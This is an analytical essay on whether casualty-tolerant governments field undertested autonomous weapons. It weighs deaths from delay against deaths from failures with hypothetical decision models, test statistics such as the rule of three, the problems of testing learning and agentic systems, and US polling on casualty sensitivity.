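# Casualty tolerance and the testing of autonomous weapons

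## The claim and the terms it depends on

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on new military technology at the Pentagon, trace the idea to a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916. Its inventor, John Hays Hammond Jr., promised that it would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. By the 1980s, the US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun for defending against missiles, could detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any person.

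Before a military gives its troops an autonomous weapon, it must decide how much testing is enough. Each extra month of trials lets testers find more faults but leaves the troops without the weapon for another month.

Governments also differ in loss tolerance, their ability to accept losses without changing course. Casualty sensitivity is a narrower term for how much support for a war, or for the leader waging it, falls as the country's own soldiers are killed or wounded. Low casualty sensitivity gives a government loss tolerance, but so do repression and censorship. A government that can hide its soldiers' deaths can accept them even if its public cares about casualties.

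A common argument is that governments that tolerate losses can field weakly tested autonomous weapons because their leaders face few consequences when the weapons fail. To field a weapon is to give it to units for use in operations. According to this argument, these governments get the weapons sooner, and cautious governments must then follow or fall behind. If they follow, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because others have done so or because it expects them to.

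### Who hurries, and why

An official version of the argument appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commissioners wrote that Russia had a history of deploying "risky and under-tested weapon systems". They expected success in battle to depend more and more on AI, and thought this could push states to field new and untested systems quickly. They opposed a global ban partly because Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, so a treaty would mainly add to the pressure on countries that obey international law. The popular version appears in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, which Conn (2017) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. The article says many people fear that countries with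 lower safety standards could quickly pull ahead.

The part about following or falling behind has since entered Pentagon policy. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Scharre (2021) warns in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the mere perception of a race may be enough to make states cut corners on testing.

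Conn does not mention casualties, and the commissioners' remark about Russia concerns its record with weapons, not how many military deaths Moscow can tolerate. Low standards and a high tolerance for losses are separate things, but the common claim is that one causes the other.

One could just as easily argue that a state with low casualty tolerance will rush autonomous weapons into use. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig 2012) starts from the premise that democracies have an especially low tolerance for casualties, because rising losses reduce public support and liberal societies put a high value on individual life. The effect is weaker in wars of national survival than in "wars of choice" such as humanitarian missions. In the latter, a leader may face what Schörnig calls a casualty trap, a stalemate in which the army stops operating to avoid further deaths and so never completes its mission.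 Unmanned weapons offer a way out by replacing soldiers with equipment. On this account, NATO states were eager for these benefits and anxious to protect troops already deployed, so they fielded drones that were not mature by earlier standards. Heller (2023) likewise lists the protection of one's own forces, along with precision and speed, among the advantages behind an "increasingly frantic race" for autonomous weapons.

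Casualty aversion is therefore a reason both to test an autonomous weapon for longer, because a faulty weapon can kill the people using it, and to stop testing sooner, because soldiers must do the dangerous job until the weapon is in use. The definition of casualty aversion does not determine which reason is stronger.

Others doubt that casualties matter much in either direction. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, blames the slow American adoption of autonomous drones on entrenched culture, cumbersome bureaucracy and a run-down industrial base, among other things. He thinks a total war with an equal adversary would remove most of these barriers, though factories and replacements for Chinese components would still take time. In his account, the military changes in response to threat. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*,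 from the US Army War College's press, attributes the differences between militaries to the constraints they work under and how they buy weapons, and treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system of adoption.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes about nuclear forces, but two of his points also apply to autonomous weapons. He argues that militaries want their systems to work, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well. People who worry about a race to the bottom assume that states will feel pressure to use algorithms where the technology isn't ready. If the technology improves fast, accidents become rarer, and if it improves slowly, officers are more likely to judge it unready and not use it. Horowitz sees the greatest danger in between, when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy a system that still has flaws.

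He also argues that autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, since a pilot with a loaded aircraft can attack the palace. Machines let a few loyalists run large units from a central command post. A dictator might therefore badly want autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to how many conscript deaths the regime can tolerate.

These accounts are hard for outside observers to tell apart because a single hasty deployment fits all of them. If an autocracy at war fields a new drone after a few weeks of trials, its leaders may care little about casualties, but they may also be losing, short of money, or afraid of their officers. If a democracy does the same, its leaders may want to spare their infantry, or they may just fear the enemy.

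### Soldiers, civilians and machines

A claim about "tolerance" has to specify what is being tolerated, because an autonomous weapon can fail in ways that hurt different people, or nobody. It can mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one and commit friendly fire, an attack that hits the attacker's own or allied forces. It can fail to stop an incoming missile, which then kills the crew the weapon was guarding. It can mistake a bus for a troop carrier and kill civilians. It can also fly into a tree, and the army loses only a drone.

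Governments do not weigh these losses equally. Sauer and Schörnig, drawing on earlier research, describe a ranking in which democracies put their own civilians first, their own soldiers second and the other side's civilians third. On this view, democracies show restraint towards foreign civilians only while victory and low casualties on their own side look secure. A state can therefore be very sensitive to deaths among its soldiers and much less sensitive to deaths among foreign civilians.

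The loss of machines matters least, by a long way. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, predicts that nobody will march to bring "our machines" home. A casualty-averse state can therefore send out thousands of unreliable drones without becoming less concerned for its soldiers, provided that the failures only waste drones. Conversely, an army that readily accepts infantry losses may guard a scarce air-defence battery with great care because it cannot build another.

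This narrows the common claim considerably, because tolerance for military deaths directly explains weak testing only when the failures kill the state's own troops. When an undertested weapon mostly crashes, what matters is how much money the government is willing to lose. When it mostly hits bystanders, what matters is the government's regard for the laws of war and for foreign opinion. Much of NSCAI's criticism of Russia and China is of this last kind, since it doubts that they have procedures to keep such weapons within the law.

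### How much the machine decides

Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, and they object to asking whether it is autonomous.

Remotely piloted drones are at the low end of autonomy. A person controls the aircraft's flight and weapons from a distance and is "in the loop", meaning that the drone fires only when the operator tells it to. Testers have to check the airframe, the radio link and the warhead, but a person still decides what to hit.

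Next is automated final guidance, in which a person picks the target and the weapon steers itself over the last stretch. American bombs in Vietnam guided themselves onto bridges that humans had identified. In a small drone, the same function lets the attack continue after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Testers must now also check whether the tracker stays on the chosen object when smoke drifts across it or a similar vehicle passes in front.

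Ship and missile defences such as the Close-In Weapon System and Patriot can find and fire at threats on their own while a person watches and can intervene. The person is then "on the loop", but only for as long as there is time to intervene. Such a system has to distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft within seconds.

At the far end, with the human "out of the loop", a commander sets an area and a class of targets, and the machine decides which objects belong to the class and attacks them. Diplomats have tried to say where on this scale an "autonomous weapon" begins. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by a UN expert group, covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if a human has set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the group heard in a later session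 that a weapon that picks its own objects within a given class still counts. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, AFP reported in The Express Tribune (2026). Horowitz and Kahn say that the text characterises these weapons but does not yet define them.

How much testing an autonomous weapon needs depends as much on where it is used as on its software. NSCAI compared a weapon left for a long time in a changing city with a similar one left for the same time underwater or in space, where little happens that its designers did not foresee. The weapon in the city may need a human to authorise its actions more often. It also needs far more testing, because it will meet far more things that it must not attack. We therefore can't infer much about how an army's drones were tested from a report that they are "autonomous". Much of the autonomy in current use is fairly simple. *Safe and Effective*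 (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the autonomy that guides drones in Ukraine "basic".

### What counts as testing

Verification here means all the testing and analysis a military does before using a weapon to try to show that it does what it should and fails rarely enough. The developer first checks the weapon against its specification, usually on a range it knows well and with operators it trained. In later operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions, including fatigue, bad weather and radio jamming. These conditions expose faults that the engineers had no chance to see.

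In a separate stage, lawyers review whether soldiers can use the weapon lawfully, chiefly whether they can distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A senior official then decides whether to approve the weapon for use. According to NSCAI, the 2012 US directive required two approvals for lethal autonomous weapons, one when development began and another before fielding.

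A software update can turn a tested weapon into an untested one, which is a good reason to agree with Davidovic and Regan (2023), who argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that testing should run from "cradle to grave". Even a cautious state that completes every existing stage of testing may not know how often its weapon will fail. NSCAI's companion chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, concluded that methods made for older weapons cannot give enough assurance about AI and called for "an entirely new type".

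"Weakly tested" can mean several things. A state may run field trials without a legal review, or rely on the manufacturer's figures instead of running field trials. It may use combat as the operational test, where its own soldiers are closest to any failures. Scharre notes that militaries can also move slowly through one stage and take shortcuts in another. The date a weapon reached the troops is therefore a poor measure of how well it was tested.

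### The links in the chain

With these distinctions in hand, the common claim comes apart into six steps, and it needs all of them.

1. **Tolerance reaches the people who decide.** States differ lastingly in loss tolerance, and the difference affects the officials who choose when to stop testing. A president's indifference to casualties does nothing if a colonel in the test office never feels it.
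2. **The tolerance fits the failure.** The losses that an undertested weapon causes are losses this particular government can accept, whether of soldiers, civilians or machines.
3. **Tolerant states do test less, and tolerance is the reason.** Threat, poverty, industrial habits and distrust of the army must not explain the haste equally well.
4. **Less testing pays.** The time gained must be worth more than the failures cost. This is the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that effort spent on safety slows a competitor or weakens its product. Steckler gives a reason to doubt it: gutting the Pentagon's testing could discourage adoption, because troops will use AI systems only as widely as they trust them.
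5. **Cautious states notice and respond by testing less.** They could instead spend more, build countermeasures, or test faster with more staff and better ranges. They will also often be guessing, since Russia and China keep their testing processes secret, "if they exist at all", in the words of NSCAI.
6. **The lower standard lasts.** Laws, directives, courts, allies and the military's own testers must fail to hold it up or restore it.

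Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 26 per cent. Some steps can hold even if others fail. If the fifth fails, loss-tolerant states field bad weapons but cautious states keep their standards. If the first fails and casualty-averse democracies are the first to hurry, the last three steps can still hold, but the democracies' more loss-tolerant rivals may be the ones that lower their standards in response.

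## How concern for soldiers' lives enters the decision to stop testing

Suppose an army has a drone that can carry out attacks it now assigns to infantry. It can issue the drone today, or keep testing it for three more months while engineers look for faults and fix them. Casualty aversion gives the army a reason for each choice.

A simple model can weigh the two reasons against each other. Its numbers are hypothetical and serve only to show which quantities matter.

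### A worked example

Suppose that delaying a drone's deployment by three months leads to the deaths of 60 soldiers whom it would have replaced. The drone will fly 5,000 missions over its service life, regardless of when it enters service. It would fail on 2% of them if deployed today, and on 1% after three more months of testing and repair. Each failure kills an average of 0.5 of the army's own soldiers and 1 civilian.

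If the army fields the drone now, it can expect 100 failures, which kill 50 soldiers and 100 civilians. If it waits, it can expect half as many failures and deaths from them. Waiting therefore saves 25 soldiers and 50 civilians, but 60 soldiers die because of the delay. The result is 35 more dead soldiers and 50 fewer dead civilians, so waiting is better only if a civilian counts for more than 0.7 of a soldier (35 divided by 50). Sauer and Schörnig's ranking puts foreign civilians below a democracy's own soldiers, but it doesn't specify whether they count for less than 0.7 as much.

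Suppose each failure kills 2 of the army's own soldiers, perhaps because the drone works beside them. Waiting then saves 100 soldiers and loses 60, so it is worthwhile even for a government that gives civilians no weight.

| Own soldiers killed per failure | Soldiers lost by waiting | Soldiers saved by waiting | Civilians saved by waiting | Waiting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 50 | a civilian counts for more than 1.2 soldiers |
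| 0.5 | 60 | 25 | 50 | a civilian counts for more than 0.7 of a soldier |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 50 | always |

In general, waiting pays when

N × d × (s + v × c) > D

where N is the number of missions, d the drop in the failure rate, s and c the soldiers and civilians killed per failure, v the weight of a civilian relative to a soldier, and D the soldiers lost through delay. In the example, N × d is 50 failures avoided.

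### What a higher regard for soldiers changes

A government that comes to care twice as much about its soldiers will give twice as much weight to both the 60 deaths from delay and the 25 deaths from failures. If failures could kill only soldiers, how much a government cares about them should therefore not affect when it stops testing. People who expect loss-tolerant states to test less are usually thinking only of the deaths from failures.

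The value a government puts on its soldiers' lives affects its decision when it weighs them against something else, such as civilians' lives. In the original example, waiting saves 25 soldiers and 50 civilians but loses 60 soldiers. A government that counts a civilian as half a soldier values the lives saved at 25 + 25 = 50 soldiers, fewer than the 60 lost, so it fields the drone now. If it then halves the value it puts on soldiers but not civilians, the lives saved are worth 25 + 50 = 75 soldiers, and it keeps testing. Here greater tolerance of military deaths leads to more testing. This case is probably rare, since a government that cares little about its own dead is unlikely to care much about foreign civilians. If it discounts both equally, its decision doesn't change.

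Money and military advantage matter more in practice. Three more months of trials cost money, and the army fights without the weapon in the meantime. If each failure kills 2 soldiers, waiting saves 40 soldiers on balance. A casualty-averse government will pay for the extra trials and a loss-tolerant one may not, as is commonly claimed. If each failure kills 0.5 soldiers, waiting leads to 35 more soldiers' deaths on balance, so the casualty-averse government has the stronger reason to hurry. Whether concern for soldiers' lives favours more testing or less therefore depends on whom the failures kill, and its influence on the decision grows with the value the government puts on those lives.

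Even a government that is right to extend testing once must stop eventually. Suppose a second three months of testing would halve the failure rate again, from 1% to 0.5%. That would avoid only 25 failures. At 2 soldiers' lives per failure, it would save 50 soldiers, but another 60 would die because of the delay, so the second extension would not be justified if only soldiers' lives were counted.

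Besides leading to repairs, testing helps officials decide whether to buy the weapon at all. Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed (2024), in *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory*, imagine a defence system that costs $400 million to build and is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or nothing. Building it untested has an expected value of $100 million. A $20 million test that reveals whether the system is good raises the expected value to $280 million, because the ministry then builds it only if it is. By the same arithmetic, the test is worth doing if its cost plus the harm done by delay, valued in dollars, is less than $200 million.

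Under the method of Ferry and colleagues, officials who have already decided to accept a system would typically stop testing at once, since no result could change what they do. Once a minister has promised the troops a weapon by spring, concern for soldiers can no longer affect testing through the choice to accept or reject the weapon, though tests can still find faults to fix. Ferry and colleagues also admit that it is hard to get officials to put numbers on their priorities, because doing so "forces hidden assumptions into the light". A test office is unlikely to have an agreed value for an infantryman's life. Concern for soldiers is more likely to enter the decision as an urgent request from the front, which favors less testing, or as a maximum failure rate in the specification, which favors more.

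Drug regulators face a similar choice. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept to minimise total harm. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, the paper puts the best limit at 27.9%, because the disease is deadly and has no existing therapy, so the harm from delay justifies accepting weaker evidence. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, the best limit is stricter than 2.5%.

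RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) applies the idea to driverless cars. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. Releasing the cars early saves more lives partly because they improve by driving, and armies that test weapons in combat hope for the same improvement. Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers, also warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and cause the most deaths of any outcome.

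Neither medicine nor road safety is a perfect parallel for war. A patient who takes a new drug bears the risks of both the disease and the drug, whereas fielding a weapon early can save soldiers but kill civilians. Unlike a disease or a road, an enemy also studies a new weapon and looks for ways to defeat it.

### What failure-free trials can show

The example assumed that the army knows its drone's failure rate. Testers have to run trials to find that rate, and they need a great many if it is low.

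If the drone's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that would still give such a run a 5% chance, testers set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" works for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

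Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to show that a drone's failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. An army that has flown its drone 100 times without a failure can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%, which isn't enough to distinguish a drone that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time.

Failure-free runs are also hard to get. A drone whose true failure rate is 1% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and even one with a rate of 0.1% will fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs. If one failure occurs, testers need about 470 trials in total to support the same 1% bound.

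If a range can stage five realistic trials a day, 300 trials take two months and 3,000 take about 20 months. If each month of delay loses 20 soldiers, as in the example, the longer series would lose about 400. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would avoid 45 failures over 5,000 missions, which would save 90 soldiers even at two lost per failure. So a government that cared only about its own soldiers would not wait for the longer series during a war. It could build more ranges or rely on simulation, but the reliability of simulated trials depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

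This problem is older than AI. In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel concluded that the Pentagon could not afford enough operational tests of most complicated weapons to reach the usual levels of statistical confidence. The panel recommended combining operational results with earlier developmental tests and data from related systems, and using the kind of decision theory that Ferry and colleagues later applied.

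The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. Software trials often aren't independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes a string of mistakes after a sudden change in road conditions. Similarly, a drone might complete 300 trials in clear weather without a failure, then fail repeatedly during a week of fog.

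Salako and Zhao worked out how much confidence a cautious assessor can have without being sure that test results are independent. Sometimes the doubt makes little difference. In other cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a long run of successes may mean only that one success makes the next more likely. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the software will eventually lose confidence even as good results come in. Testing is then futile and cannot make up for poor engineering beforehand.

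### Why autonomy is hard to test

Testers of an autonomous weapon must also test its judgement, whereas testers of a remotely piloted drone can leave much of the judgement to the pilot, who sees fog and adjusts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists mission variables such as weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy's actions, and estimates that the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Running 300 trials, or even 3,000, would therefore cover almost none of these combinations.

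Testers of ordinary machines can use a few trials to predict the results of trials they haven't run. An engineer who has measured a bomb's fall at two heights can use physics to predict its fall at a height in between. For a component built by machine learning, according to the guidebook, there may be no such underlying model that predicts the outputs. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, points out that traditional testing still works for autonomous machines that combine a few sensors or act when a reading crosses a set threshold, because few things can vary.

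IDA adds that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps all at once. Two quite different weapons can therefore have the same average failure rate of 2%. One might fail occasionally, on scattered missions, while the other works for weeks until the enemy paints its vehicles a new colour and every drone on the front fails on the same morning. A commander should treat these weapons differently, although the model does not distinguish between them.

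#### Why old results lose their value

A test result describes one version of a weapon in one set of conditions, and in war both change.

Developers often update the software to fix problems found in testing, and a fix may break something else. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which deals with driverless cars, concludes that each new software version needs some road testing, although earlier evidence can reduce the amount. If an army updates its drone's software every month and runs five trials a day, it gets at most about 150 trials of each version. If it counts only those trials, it can never show that the failure rate is below 2%.

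Militaries also use the weapon in new environments. The guidebook describes an autonomous aircraft that relies on GPS and was designed for surveillance in a minor conflict, but then has to fly in a major war where the enemy jams GPS. Davidovic and Regan point out that each new environment may call for new tests, and that it is hard to define what counts as new. A forest in winter may be a new environment for an image classifier that learned its targets in summer.

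Finally, the enemy adapts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says "the adversary always gets a vote" and warns that rushing to field systems for fear of losing to China will leave troops to discover in battle that the systems don't work as intended.

Shanahan meant this as a reason to test properly, but it can also support earlier fielding. In the earlier example, each drone failure kills 2 soldiers. If the enemy changes its camouflage after the first 1,000 missions and the failure rate returns to 2%, three months of testing prevents 10 failures and saves 20 soldiers, but the delay leads to 60 deaths. An army in that position would do better to field the drone and keep testing it during the fighting. If the extra months taught the engineers to cope with camouflage in general, the benefit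 would last and waiting would again be the better choice.

#### Weapons that learn

A weapon with fixed, hand-written rules behaves the same way whenever conditions are the same. A trained model that its developers have frozen also stays the same between updates, although its rules are harder to read. A weapon that keeps learning in use changes without an update, and the guidebook calls its test results only a "snapshot". In the guidebook's example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it avoid brown ground it should cross. Such a system may also forget its training for rare situations because it encounters common ones much more often. The guidebook describes this kind of learning as not yet widespread.

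The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, excluded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward) and generative AI until testers had mature procedures for them. For the systems it covered, it required programme managers to set criteria for when to retest them after fielding. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI programme and a conventional software programme through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that the core guidance gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage a decline in its performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to work out the rest for itself.

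The newest systems are even harder to test. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight assumptions behind them. They argue that AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools and sources, weaken all eight. One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. But an agent's early steps shape its later ones, so a small difference at the start can lead to a different plan. Another is that results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system, yet an agent with a memory can behave differently next month even if nobody has changed its software.

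Richard and colleagues studied command systems, which advise officers. They ran no experiments and reasoned mostly from the properties of agents. Their argument applies to a weapon only if it plans or remembers in the same way, and a drone that only keeps its aim on a chosen tank does neither. For systems that do, they propose that officials repeatedly decide whether to field them and treat the evidence as valid only until a set date. In the model, the army would then no longer choose a single day to stop testing.

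### Cheap drones and air defences

The kind of weapon affects nearly every number in the model. For example, most failures of a cheap one-way drone, which flies into its target and explodes, only waste the drone. If one failure in twenty kills a soldier and none kills a civilian, the three months of testing saves 2.5 soldiers but leads to the deaths of 60, so a casualty-averse army should issue the drone at once. Trials are also cheap, since 300 drones at an assumed $1,000 each cost $300,000. The answer changes if the drone searches for targets on its own near friendly trenches or in a town, because more of its failures then kill someone.

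An air-defence system that works near friendly aircraft may shoot one of them down, as American Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003. If delaying deployment for testing leads to 60 deaths, the tests make up for them by preventing just five mistakes that would each kill all 12 people aboard a helicopter. Concern for soldiers' lives is therefore a strong reason to test, but live tests are expensive. If an interceptor missile costs $3 million, 300 live shots cost $900 million, so testers must depend heavily on simulated attacks. Delay also endangers soldiers when missiles are already falling on their base.

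CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety rules to uncrewed weapons, since a failed test may destroy an expensive machine but doesn't put lives at risk the way a failed test of a crewed aircraft does. A casualty-averse military can therefore take more risks when testing an uncrewed aircraft than a crewed one, and so finish testing sooner without lowering the standard the aircraft must meet.

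An army can also decide when to stop testing each of a weapon's functions separately. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper by Davidovic and Regan, favours gradual fielding, in which troops get some functions while tests of the riskier ones continue. The army in the example could first use its drone against isolated positions, where a failure is unlikely to hit anyone, and keep it away from its own infantry until the failure rate falls. The paper also recommends comparing a weapon with the available alternatives, including a human doing the job. In the example, the army loses 20 soldiers a month when humans do the job.

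### War and peace

In peacetime no infantry die while the army waits, so the expected deaths from delay depend on the chance that war breaks out in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 5% over the next three months, and the chance that the drone ever goes to war is 50%. Waiting then loses 3 soldiers on average (5% of 60) and, at 0.5 soldiers lost per failure, saves 12.5 (half of 25). An army that counted only soldiers' lives should therefore test the drone for another three months, though in wartime it should have fielded the same drone at once. A casualty-averse state at peace should test for longer, and a loss-tolerant one gains little from haste except money or a lead over a rival.

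Delaying a weapon leads to more deaths during war, especially when fighting is heavy. If the army were losing 600 soldiers every three months in the job the drone could do, it should field the drone even if each failure killed 2 soldiers, because waiting would prevent only 100 deaths from failures. States that tolerate losses often suffer more of them, so they may save more lives by fielding a weapon early, even if their leaders value each life as much as a cautious government would.

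## What publics punish: dead soldiers, dead civilians and failed machines

A government has a political reason to test a weapon well if somebody will punish it when the weapon fails. Political scientists have studied this punishment mostly for the deaths of a country's own soldiers, and mostly in the United States, which has long series of wartime polls.

### Counting casualties

In the early 1970s the American political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support for both wars started at about the same level and then fell. The two declines looked very similar once he plotted support against the logarithm of all American casualties up to the date of each poll. Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, quotes the key passage in order to attack it. Each time total casualties grew tenfold, support dropped by about 15 percentage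 points. As a formula,

support = a − 15 × log₁₀ C

where C is the number of casualties so far and a is a constant that sets the starting level.

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a friendly column for an enemy one and kills or wounds 50 soldiers. If the army has had 100 casualties in the war so far, the total rises to 150 and support falls by 15 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 2.6 points. If the army has already had 10,000 casualties, the total rises to 10,050 and support falls by about 0.03 points, roughly one-eightieth as much.

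Under this formula, a government can become tolerant of losses just by having suffered many. Two countries with identical publics and constitutions would react very differently to a friendly-fire accident if one were in the first week of a small intervention and the other in the third year of a large war. An outside observer could easily mistake this for a difference in national character.

The formula can't be used to decide whether to hurry a weapon into service, though, because it implies that late in a bloody war further deaths do less political damage, whether they result from delay or from the weapon's failures. It also breaks down at very low numbers, where it implies that a president loses 15 points when casualties rise from one to ten.

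Miller's main objection is that total casualties rise as a war goes on, so a decline in support that seems to be due to casualties may be due to the passage of time, or to anything else that changes with it. A running total also never falls, so a formula based on it cannot explain why support sometimes recovers. In August 1950, according to an article on History News Network, 66% of Americans supported the Korean War, although 5,000 of their soldiers had died. By December, after China entered the war and inflicted a series of defeats, support had fallen to 39%. It rose again once American forces stopped the Chinese offensive and began their own, even as the number of dead passed 20,000.

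Gartner and Segura reanalysed Mueller's data in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and found that recent casualties affect opinion as well as the total, particularly while losses are accelerating. In later work on the same two wars, Gartner and Segura (2021) found that recent losses and losses from people's own area explained changes in opinion better than the logarithm of the national total did. An accident that kills a dozen soldiers from one town might therefore affect opinion a great deal there and hardly at all elsewhere.

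The Iraq War fits this less well. In *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, Bahador and Walker analysed more than 400 polls from the war's first six years. They found that total casualties to date explained the decline in support better than recent losses did, whether the fighting was escalating or dying down. Researchers therefore agree that casualties are associated with falling support, but disagree about whether to measure total or recent losses.

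### The same public in different wars

Mueller's *The Iraq Syndrome* argues that the only remarkable thing about public opinion on the Iraq war is how fast support fell compared with earlier wars. According to a Cato Institute commentary, support dropped below 50% after about 19,000 American battle deaths in Korea and about the same number in Vietnam, but after only about 1,500 in Iraq.

Mueller's slope shows how big that difference is. An increase from 1,500 deaths to 19,000 is about 1.1 powers of ten, which should lower support by 16 or 17 points if deaths and total casualties grow in proportion. So if the public had reacted to the Iraq War as it did to Korea or Vietnam, about 66% would have supported the war when only 50% did. The Second World War is an exception in the other direction. Mueller reported that early in 1944, only 14% of Americans expected to think later that entering the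 war had been a mistake.

Americans' tolerance for deaths thus varied by a factor of more than ten between wars, under the same constitution, so anyone who claims that democracies tolerate few losses has to specify the war.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler offered the best-known explanation for such differences. They argued that people tolerate casualties if they think the war is right and, above all, if they expect it to succeed. This would explain the Korean polls, in which support followed the front line. Their evidence included polls on Iraq, which they divided into phases, and critics called the division artificial. It is also hard to tell whether expecting success leads people to support a war or the reverse, since someone who has turned against a war for other reasons may start telling pollsters that it will fail.

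If this theory is right, a weapon's failures can hurt a government both by adding to the dead and by making the army look as if it is losing. An air-defence system that lets missiles through for a week could give that impression even if few people died. But a weapon that arrives too late to stop an enemy offensive gives the same impression, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer long testing.

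### What officials think the public will bear

Officers and officials, not voters, decide when to stop testing a weapon, and they act on what they believe voters will tolerate.

American leaders seem to underestimate the public's tolerance for casualties. History News Network reports that 78% of officers, and nearly as many civilian leaders, agreed that the public would rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. *The Casualty-Aversion Myth* (2004), by Lacquement, a US Army officer, compares leaders' views with the public's, using a survey that Feaver and Gelpi had analysed. Between September 1998 and June 1999, 623 officers, 683 civilian leaders who had never served and 1,001 members of the public said how many American deaths they would accept in three hypothetical missions.

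| Mission | Officers | Civilian leaders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Stop Iraq getting weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against China | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

The public's figure was the highest every time. It was 24 times the officers' figure for Congo but only 16% higher than theirs for Taiwan, where the mission was a conventional war against a major power.

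I would not rely on the exact numbers or treat 6,861 as a limit that a president could safely approach. The question began with the number of casualties the United States had suffered in earlier conflicts, from 43 in Somalia to about 400,000 in the Second World War, which may have made a few thousand seem small.

Still, the mistaken belief affected how NATO fought the Kosovo war of 1999. President Clinton announced on the first night that he did not intend to send ground troops, and NATO aircraft bombed from 15,000 feet. According to Lacquement, this kept NATO's crews safe, but it let Serbian forces disperse and hide and made accidental civilian deaths more likely. Commanders also kept their Apache attack helicopters out of Kosovo, partly for fear of losses. One Air Force officer said that if the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević "kills one U.S. pilot, he wins".

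Officials who think this way will act as if the public were casualty-averse, even if it isn't. The decision to fly high over Kosovo suggests that they would hurry to field a drone that keeps pilots out of range.

### Whose deaths count

Democracies may care about military deaths and still be willing to go to war if few of their soldiers will die. Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* that the average voter finds force more attractive when there are few military deaths and a rich minority pays most of the bill. A democracy will therefore build an army with a lot of equipment and few soldiers. Economic inequality strengthens the temptation because it shifts more of the tax bill onto the rich.

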